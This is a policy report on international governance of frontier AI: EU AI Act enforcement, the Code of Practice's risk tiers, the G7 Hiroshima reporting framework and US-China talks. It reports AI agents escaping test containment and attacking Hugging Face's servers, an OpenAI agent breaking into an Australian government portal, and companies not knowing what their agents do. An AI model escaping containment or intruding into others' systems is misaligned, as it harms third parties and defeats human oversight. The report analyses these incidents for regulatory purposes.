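Most of the 21 probably don't have a model with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They also called on the AI Office to add guidance. Mistral, which missed the Paris deadline for a safety framework, must now submit one to a regulator if it has a model with systemic risk.

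Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they have to show compliance by other means, and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that they give up the legal certainty signatories get. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, Meta and Chinese developers must therefore still assess and mitigate that risk. But they have not promised to write risk tiers, so the AI Office may not have comparable criteria from them.

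### Convergence or a slow loosening

Each company writes its own criteria, but there are good reasons to expect them to converge. Only a few companies are involved, and the AI Office can read all the signatories' Frameworks and see which is the most lax. It also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Each Framework has to be state of the art, which the drafters define as going beyond common practice, so a better method at one company puts pressure on the others to match it.

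Companies seem to be converging on which risks they cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, but it later signed the Code, which requires it to define risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, though the Code may not have caused that change.

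The worry is that companies will agree on the list of dangers and then raise the level of risk they tolerate, because a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Anthropic has revised its policy more often than most companies, and some changes have made it stricter and others looser.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
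| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors do, and introduced regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Let a trust that oversees the company request outside reviews | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
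| July 2026 | Ruled out counting AI-driven research as a "dramatic acceleration" if overall progress stays constant | Narrower |

The February 2026 change to Anthropic's policy matters most for a shared ceiling. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model for safety if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

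Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. The Trump administration makes the same kind of argument about China, and neither argument is foolish. But if every company accepts this reasoning, the least careful one sets the risk ceiling for all of them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

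Anthropic made this change after signing the Code, so the Code did not prevent it. However, the Code has no exception for competition. A signatory may proceed only if its model's risks are acceptable, whatever other companies are doing, so Anthropic's promise to the EU may be stricter than its own policy. But the Code does not define "acceptable" or specify whether a company may count a model's benefits, or the danger of falling behind, when it writes its criteria. Anthropic's risk reports do weigh risks against benefits.

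The drafters limited comparisons with other models in one place. A company can skip some duties if its model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model", but it must have detailed inside knowledge of the earlier model, which is therefore usually one of its own. The security commitment has a looser exemption, which applies if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model. This is sensible, because few thieves would steal a model when they can download a better one. But it also means that a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as one in China, can relax a signatory's duties by publishing a strong model.

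So far, the evidence that the ceilings will loosen is stronger than the evidence that they will converge. Two leading companies' policies take competitors' behaviour into account, while the clearest convergence is in the list of dangers and the format of the documents. This could change if the AI Office rejected a company's tier as too lax, because the other signatories would then know roughly where the limit was. The Office does not appear to have done so publicly. Anthropic thinks that third parties should decide which safety arguments are good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

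Other governments would find it hard to copy the European limits even if the AI Office did make them more alike. EU law requires the Office to protect companies' confidential information, and companies may remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish. US or Chinese officials could read the Code and adopt its procedure, but they might not be able to see the risk tiers that companies had agreed with the Office.

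## The dispute over EU rules for American AI developers

Most of the frontier developers that send their risk tiers to the AI Office are American, and the Trump administration objects to foreign regulators having power over American companies. Until August 2026 the Office could not fine anyone, so the two sides argued mainly about the rules rather than their enforcement. Since then the Office has begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

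### How the AI Act reaches outside Europe

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model, free or paid, on the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters (Article 2). A company in San Francisco that sells a bank in Milan access to its model has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. Under Article 54, the American company must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact.

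The Act also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU, as Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché l'Europa prepara correzioni alla sua legge sull'IA* notes. But Article 2 applies this rule to AI systems, meaning finished applications such as hiring software, rather than to the underlying models. A frontier developer that kept its model out of Europe altogether would probably escape the duties in Article 55.

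The duties fall mostly on American companies because few others train models above the compute threshold. About 80 per cent of AI technology comes from outside Europe, according to Demokraatti's *Suomalaiskomissaari Demokraatille* (2025). An American official might well be suspicious of a threshold that covers so few European companies. However, France and Germany opposed binding rules in 2023, and they would have had less reason to do so if they had expected the rules to affect only American companies.

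### The American objections

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum called *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. In it he complained that foreign governments exert "extraterritorial authority" over American companies. He threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations discriminate against those companies, burden them disproportionately, or are meant to transfer their money or intellectual property. The memorandum is mostly about digital services taxes and does not name the AI Act.

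Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter arguing against the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code in July, and Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also criticized the Code as unworkable, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025), but Google signed it.

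A joint EU-US statement on trade, issued on 21 August 2025, capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecom companies for traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act or the EU's laws on digital markets and online content. The EU could therefore say that it had conceded nothing on those laws, and the United States could still call any of them an unjustified barrier. The statement's main reference to AI is the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

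Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In September 2025, after the EU fined Google over its advertising business, he threatened a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to US tariffs over unfair foreign trade practices. In December, the US trade representative listed European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return.

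In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

These fines and the threats that followed them all arose from competition law. Washington would very likely respond to a fine under the AI Act too, but these cases are only indirect evidence of how. Researchers and campaigners worried that the Commission would hold back, and in an open letter they urged it to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

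### What the AI Office can do

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce, through the AI Office, the duties that had applied to general-purpose models for a year. According to Mondaq, the Office usually starts with a legally binding request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

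The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fine also applies to a company that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly. The highest fine under the three American state laws is $3 million.

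*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates a model. The Commission can demand the model's weights and as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which is sensible because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

The same regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it provisionally finds that the company has broken the Act. This is the EU's closest equivalent to a stop order for frontier models. Developers don't need a licence to release a model, but the Office can sometimes object before release. A company might challenge the power in court on the grounds that the Act provides for the Commission to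 adopt only procedural rules.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. In June 2026, 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that the EU then added 38 people to the Office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises it.

### Three months of questions

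Officials quoted in the Financial Express report said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer incidents before going public. The first formal requests went out in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

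On 9 October Virkkunen spoke to the scientific panel at its special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI. Constantin reports that she told the panel the safety requests covered three topics, one of which was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the other two as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

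The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The formal requests may have been the August ones, since Virkkunen later described only one round of questions before November.

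On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

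Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which is a serious problem for any ceiling that relies on incident reports. Fining companies for hiding incidents doesn't solve this, so the Office would need to require better monitoring, which is one of the subjects of its first requests.

Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that the Office was still analysing the first answers and that it could open investigations later. The Office was therefore probably still gathering information, although Euronews called this an investigation. Three months after the powers began, the Office had asked more pointed questions but does not appear to have fined a company or restricted a model over the incidents.

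### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

If the Office wants to punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, it must first establish that the Act applies to a model that escaped from a test before release. The Commission's position is that the duties cover a model's whole life, beginning with its large pre-training run. The Act's text supports an argument for this with three premises:

1. Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.
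2. Development comes before release, so this duty must begin before release too. The duty to notify the Commission about a large training run already does.
3. Testing is part of development, and a company that fails to contain a model during a test has failed to mitigate a risk from development.

The lawyers cited by Constantin reply that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of reach. Their case also has three premises:

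1. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market.
2. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the duties for such models do not apply to them yet.
3. OpenAI was testing the models that attacked Hugging Face and had not put them on the market.

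The lawyers' first premise has an exception, but it probably doesn't apply here. Article 2 says that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which would support the Commission's case if the phrase included the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Article 3 defines the phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it meets the Act's requirements, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

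The Commission could argue instead that the exemption covers the planned test but not the break-in that followed. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, neither of which requires attacks on other companies. This is a reasonable reading of the exemption's purpose, but it does not address the second premise, which is the Commission's biggest difficulty. A narrower exemption would help little if the model falls outside the definition. The Commission's best answer is that reading the definition so strictly would leave the words about development in Article 55 with very little effect.

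On the wording alone, the lawyers seem to have the better case for a model that its developer never meant to sell. But European courts also give weight to a law's purpose, so the Commission could still win. The position is clearer for a model already on sale. Anadolu Agency reported that the models in Anthropic's incidents were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. If Anthropic was already offering one of them in the EU when the test went wrong, the exemption for testing before release would not cover that model.

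Even if the Act applies, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack, so the case would depend on whether it was negligent, and the warning signs it missed in May and June would count against it. Gianmarco Gori, who told Soares that the Act's application to testing was unsettled, sees a similar problem in the EU's product liability rules. Under those rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and regulators may have to examine what the manufacturer did to prevent this.

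The Office can avoid much of the dispute for now by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and protect the other models they sell in the EU. Both companies have also signed the Code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could check those commitments and perhaps restrict a model's internet access until the company had fixed the problem. That would do more than a fine to prevent another attack.

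### Risk, cost or authority

The dispute does not seem to be mainly about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The Trump administration made Anthropic cut off foreign users from Mythos 5 over hacking risks, and the dangers listed in the White House Accord overlap with those in the Code. xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter and complained in particular about copyright. If the main American objection were that Europe is too strict about catastrophic risk, one would expect companies to reject the safety chapter first.

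Cost matters more to the companies, but this complaint is not only American. In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years, as The Decoder reported. They found the guidelines unclear and called the rules a threat to innovation. The frontier developers can afford safety tests and already run most of them. Delay and legal uncertainty probably cost them more than the tests do.

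For the US government, the dispute is mostly about authority. The February 2025 memorandum objects to foreign power over American companies before it discusses any particular rule. At the Paris summit that month, JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Neither cheaper compliance nor a higher compute threshold would remove this objection. The Commission's right to demand model weights could strengthen it, since Washington regards leading models as a national security matter.

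The American position is somewhat ironic because the Mythos directive also had effects abroad. By cutting off foreign nationals, the US government decided which American models Europeans could use. Since August 2026 the EU has also had the power to cut off European customers' access to an American model, but it does not appear to have done so.

The level of risk could still become the main dispute. So far the AI Office does not appear to have rejected a company's judgment that its risks are acceptable. If it restricted a model that CAISI had tested and the White House was happy to see released, the two governments would, like A and B in the earlier example, have different estimates of the same danger. Virkkunen came close to stating a limit of her own in October, when she said that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, according to cash.ch.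 But that test leaves the judgment to the company and gives it a reason to say less about the danger.

### Do EU rules already limit risk elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because it is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. Virkkunen seems to expect something like this for AI. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor* reported her saying that global technology companies take EU rules into account, though she has an obvious interest in saying so.

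Whether she is right depends on the part of the rules in question. A company trains one model for the whole world and keeps its weights in a limited number of places. If the AI Act makes the company protect those weights better, or build a test environment that agents can't leave, people in the United States and Japan benefit as much as people in the EU. The same is true if testers find a dangerous ability before release and the company fixes it in the model itself.

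A company can release a model in one region and withhold it in another. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The AI Office's strongest powers, to restrict or recall a model, apply only within the EU, so the company could go on selling the model everywhere else. Such measures would only partly protect Europeans from dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks or pandemics.

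EU rules therefore already spread some safety practices to other countries, but not a maximum level of risk. They have the most influence abroad on containment and security, because a company can hardly keep one standard for Europe and a lower one for everyone else. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, the rules would not cover models that never go on sale, and the EU would lose much of its influence over the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

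## The G7 Hiroshima Process as common ground

The risk tiers that companies send to the AI Office are mostly confidential, but several of the same companies also publish reports on how they manage AI risks. These reports use a format that the United States and the EU both helped create through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The G7 members are the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The EU also takes part in G7 meetings, but China is not a member.

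### Eleven actions for developers

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the G7 leaders announced 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to The National Law Review. The code, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, expands each principle into an action. Six of the actions bear directly on severe risk:

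1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's life, with testing by the developer and by outsiders.
2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what the model can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with governments and other developers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Invest in security, including protection for the model's weights.

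The other five concern labels for AI-generated content, safety research, the use of AI on global problems, technical standards, and data protection.

Under the first action, developers should pay attention to weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list is similar to the one in Biden's order, so the American and European governments agreed early on which dangers mattered.

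The code comes close to setting a ceiling in one sentence, which states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, because such risks are not acceptable. This covers development as well as release, which the Seoul ministers' text did less clearly. But the code doesn't define "substantial", and each developer decides whether its own risks are substantial.

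### The reporting framework

In March 2024 the G7 decided to monitor whether developers followed the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the G7 gave this job to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD launched a reporting framework at the Paris summit in February 2025.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework's first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The first two sections, which matter most for a ceiling, covered how an organisation classifies risks, including "unreasonable" ones, how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, and whether it tests in secure environments. An honest answer from OpenAI to the question about secure environments would have been valuable before the Hugging Face attack.

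The OECD released version 2.0 of the Hiroshima Process reporting framework on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), model developers, application developers and users of other companies' models now answer different questions, some of which cover AI agents. Several answers combine tick boxes with free text, which makes them easier to count.

### Who reports

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to the end of November. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports together on 2 October.

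| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

All of the growth in participation came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and recruited French companies, including the Paris transport operator RATP. This extends the framework's reach but adds little on catastrophic risk, because few of the newcomers train frontier models. Not every organization that filed in both years is a frontier developer either; one is a preparatory school in South Korea.

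Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere are among the frontier developers that filed in 2026. In May, 56 organisations pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had filed by the end of November. Mistral and Amazon were among those that had not. Meta and xAI do not appear on the list for either year.

### What the reports contain

It is unclear how many reports describe a threshold or a condition for withholding a model, but the number is probably small. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere have all published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments and could describe one, but a transport operator or a legal research service has little reason to write one.

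The first reports were weakest on the information a ceiling would require. Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of them and found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described safety tests but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Thirteen reported on the whole company, ten combined company-wide information with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. These differences in scope make the reports difficult to compare, even if they are accurate.

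The questions were partly to blame, since many took the form "Does your organization do X?" and could be answered with little more than a yes. But Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to policies on their own websites. Companies can change those pages, so a link is a poor record of what a developer promised on a given date.

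The OECD was more positive about the same round. In September 2025 it published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of 20 reports. The main findings, reported in New Telegraph's *OECD*, were that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks and that large technology firms were further ahead on systemic risks. These findings are compatible with the criticism, since a company can have good practices and describe them vaguely.

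The newest round covers AI agents better. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those reported specific ways to identify the risks, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the networks it can reach. A test of the model alone might have missed what made the Hugging Face attack possible.

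The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

### Reporting once for Washington and Brussels

A company that has signed the EU Code of Practice can reuse much of its evidence in a Hiroshima report. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the two in June 2026. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 concern something EU rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of those align strongly or partially. About 46 per cent of all the questions therefore align at least partially.

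The comparison measures how much of the Hiroshima framework the EU rules cover, but not the reverse. The EU Code's commitments are considerably more extensive than the framework's.

| Subject | Hiroshima code | What the EU Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | A list to consider as appropriate | Four compulsory risks |
| Testing | Tests by the developer and outsiders | A full assessment before release |
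| Acceptable risk | No "substantial" risks | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification |
| Serious incidents | Share information | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security | Protect the weights | A stated goal for which attackers to keep out |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |

A developer could therefore use one account of its testing, security and incident handling for both the OECD and the EU. It would have to remove confidential information from the OECD version, because the OECD bars it from the reports. It would also have to add the risk tiers and the justification to the EU version, which determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. The OECD warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

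### What the G7 has said since

At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders' statement on AI was mostly about getting governments and small businesses to use the technology. Severe risk returned to the agenda on 29 May 2026, when the G7's digital ministers acknowledged that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to help design chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) notes that they chose to study these threats without slowing the wide deployment of AI.

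The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users. They promised closer coordination on advanced AI, but much of the discussion was about access. One idea was a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries or companies use restricted American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. French president Emmanuel Macron called regulation "imperative" and criticised the American restrictions, as Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reported.

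The most specific text is a statement from an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that it covers cyber and weapons misuse, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but did not decide to create it.

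France issued this as a chair's statement, which normally summarises a meeting without committing everyone who attended. The statement attributes the view that the risks are global to the French presidency alone. This may be a drafting habit, or it may mean that at least one member would not endorse the view.

### Does the Trump administration support the process?

The US administration's Action Plan of July 2025 gives reason to doubt that the Hiroshima Process is common ground. It names the G7 and the OECD among the international bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks, and says too many such efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct". That description fits the Hiroshima code, though the plan does not single it out.

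The administration later acted more favourably towards the process. In their declaration of May 2026, G7 ministers praised the revised reporting framework, and a joint G7 declaration normally needs every member's consent. The United States also took part in the October meeting, where the chair's statement listed the framework among the existing work the G7 could use. American companies have kept filing reports under the framework.

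The United States seems to tolerate the process more than it promotes it. Even tolerance is significant, given that the same administration refused to sign the Paris statement and rejected international regulation at the UN. The Hiroshima framework is voluntary, companies write their own answers, and no foreign official can penalise them, so it avoids the objection to foreign authority that dominates the dispute over the AI Act. The framework could lose American support if it were given more force.

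### Can common reporting become a common ceiling?

Bogen and colleagues suggest that public reports could help developers agree on terms, definitions and tests, which could lead to shared standards. One could extend the argument to a ceiling. If every developer described in the same format what would make it stop, governments could compare the answers and adopt one as the limit.

Voluntary reporting can become compulsory, but it is much less clear that it turns into a limit. In 2017 an international task force recommended a voluntary format for companies to disclose their climate risks. Britain later required its largest companies to use it, but limits on emissions came from separate laws. California's SB 53 has taken AI regulation about as far as Britain's disclosure requirement took climate regulation.

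The more immediate problem is that reporting is voluntary. A ceiling has to hold for the least careful developer, who is also the least likely to file a report. Some companies that pledged to file have not done so, and have faced few consequences.

The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying their content, and no one else judges them. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participating companies objected. Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board would differ in having the authority to judge.

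OpenAI's conduct shows why judgment matters. In April 2025 the company filed its first report under the Hiroshima code, which calls for sharing information about incidents, but this did not make it share quickly. In June 2026 one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* quotes its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, admitting that it should have been "a lot faster". He supported common standards for such warnings but did not commit to a deadline.

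China's absence is the most serious objection, and the rules partly explain it. Under the terms Bogen and colleagues describe, an organisation can file only if it is based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, a related body, or in a country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek could not have filed from Hangzhou. Beijing would also have political reasons to stay away. Its 2023 Initiative opposes "exclusive groups", and Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* presents the framework as a policy package of democratic leaders.

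A Chinese company could still answer the same questions on its own website. The dangers listed in the Hiroshima code overlap heavily with the red lines in the Shanghai framework. China's Action Plan also suggests mutual recognition of safety assessments, which would be easier if all the assessments had the same format.

To help set a shared ceiling, the most useful thing each frontier developer could report is the test result that would make it stop training a model or refuse to release it. Developers that signed the Seoul commitments have already promised to set such limits. If they reported these limits side by side, the G7 governments could see how far apart they are. The governments would still have to choose one limit, and the Trump administration would have to accept the use of voluntary reports as the basis for a rule.

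## Human control and incident warnings between the United States and China

China is outside the Hiroshima Process, so its AI commitments to the United States come from talks between the two governments. By early December 2026, both governments had promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also reported an agreement on military decisions. None of these commitments limits how dangerous a model an American or Chinese company may build.

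### Five meetings, two accounts of each

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol", partly to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
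| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, and more cooperation |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva the following May. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as academic and turned to export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

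In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only that decision, so either country could still let AI analyse radar data or draw up options for a president who has ten minutes to choose. The Los Angeles Times describes the promise more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Beijing in May. Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China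 to promote AI governance*. China may have preferred the vaguer version for a practical reason, since most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can then keep those models from non-state actors.

The September summit produced the most specific agreement. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out on 25 September. According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* (2026), it announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session expected by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel.

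The White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence". China's own statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, and Reuters reported that Beijing merely valued Washington's use of the new term. The name is a minor matter, but the White House appears to have overstated the agreement on it, so its account of what Xi agreed to on other subjects needs some support from the Chinese side.

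### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

No written statement released after Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen on 19 November contains their reported agreement on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

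In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The US had not yet published its own account when that report appeared. Chinese state media also reported that Xi asked that the two countries keep AI under human control, which is a broader idea than human involvement in military decisions. Bessent was with Trump in Shenzhen, so he was well placed to know what the leaders discussed, but he may have been giving a narrower version of what Xi said. It seems safest to treat the military agreement as an oral understanding that one side has reported.

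The available accounts of the official statements do not support the claim in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails was good, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not specify any of these guardrails, and he had just told the APEC summit that he opposed anything that would stifle SI.

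The United States, China and Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its four points concern nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). None of them is about AI, although the declaration would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima promise and add Russia to it.

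### Three meanings of human control

American and Chinese officials use "human control" for three different things.

| Control over | What the two sides have said | Whom it restricts | Would it forbid the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Both promised it in Lima | Leaders and armed forces | No |
| Military action | Bessent reported an agreement | Armed forces | No |
| An AI system's own behaviour | Both endorse it in general terms | Developers and users | Yes |

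Human control over nuclear use is the clearest of these red lines and probably the easiest for both countries to accept, because a president gains little from letting a machine decide to launch.

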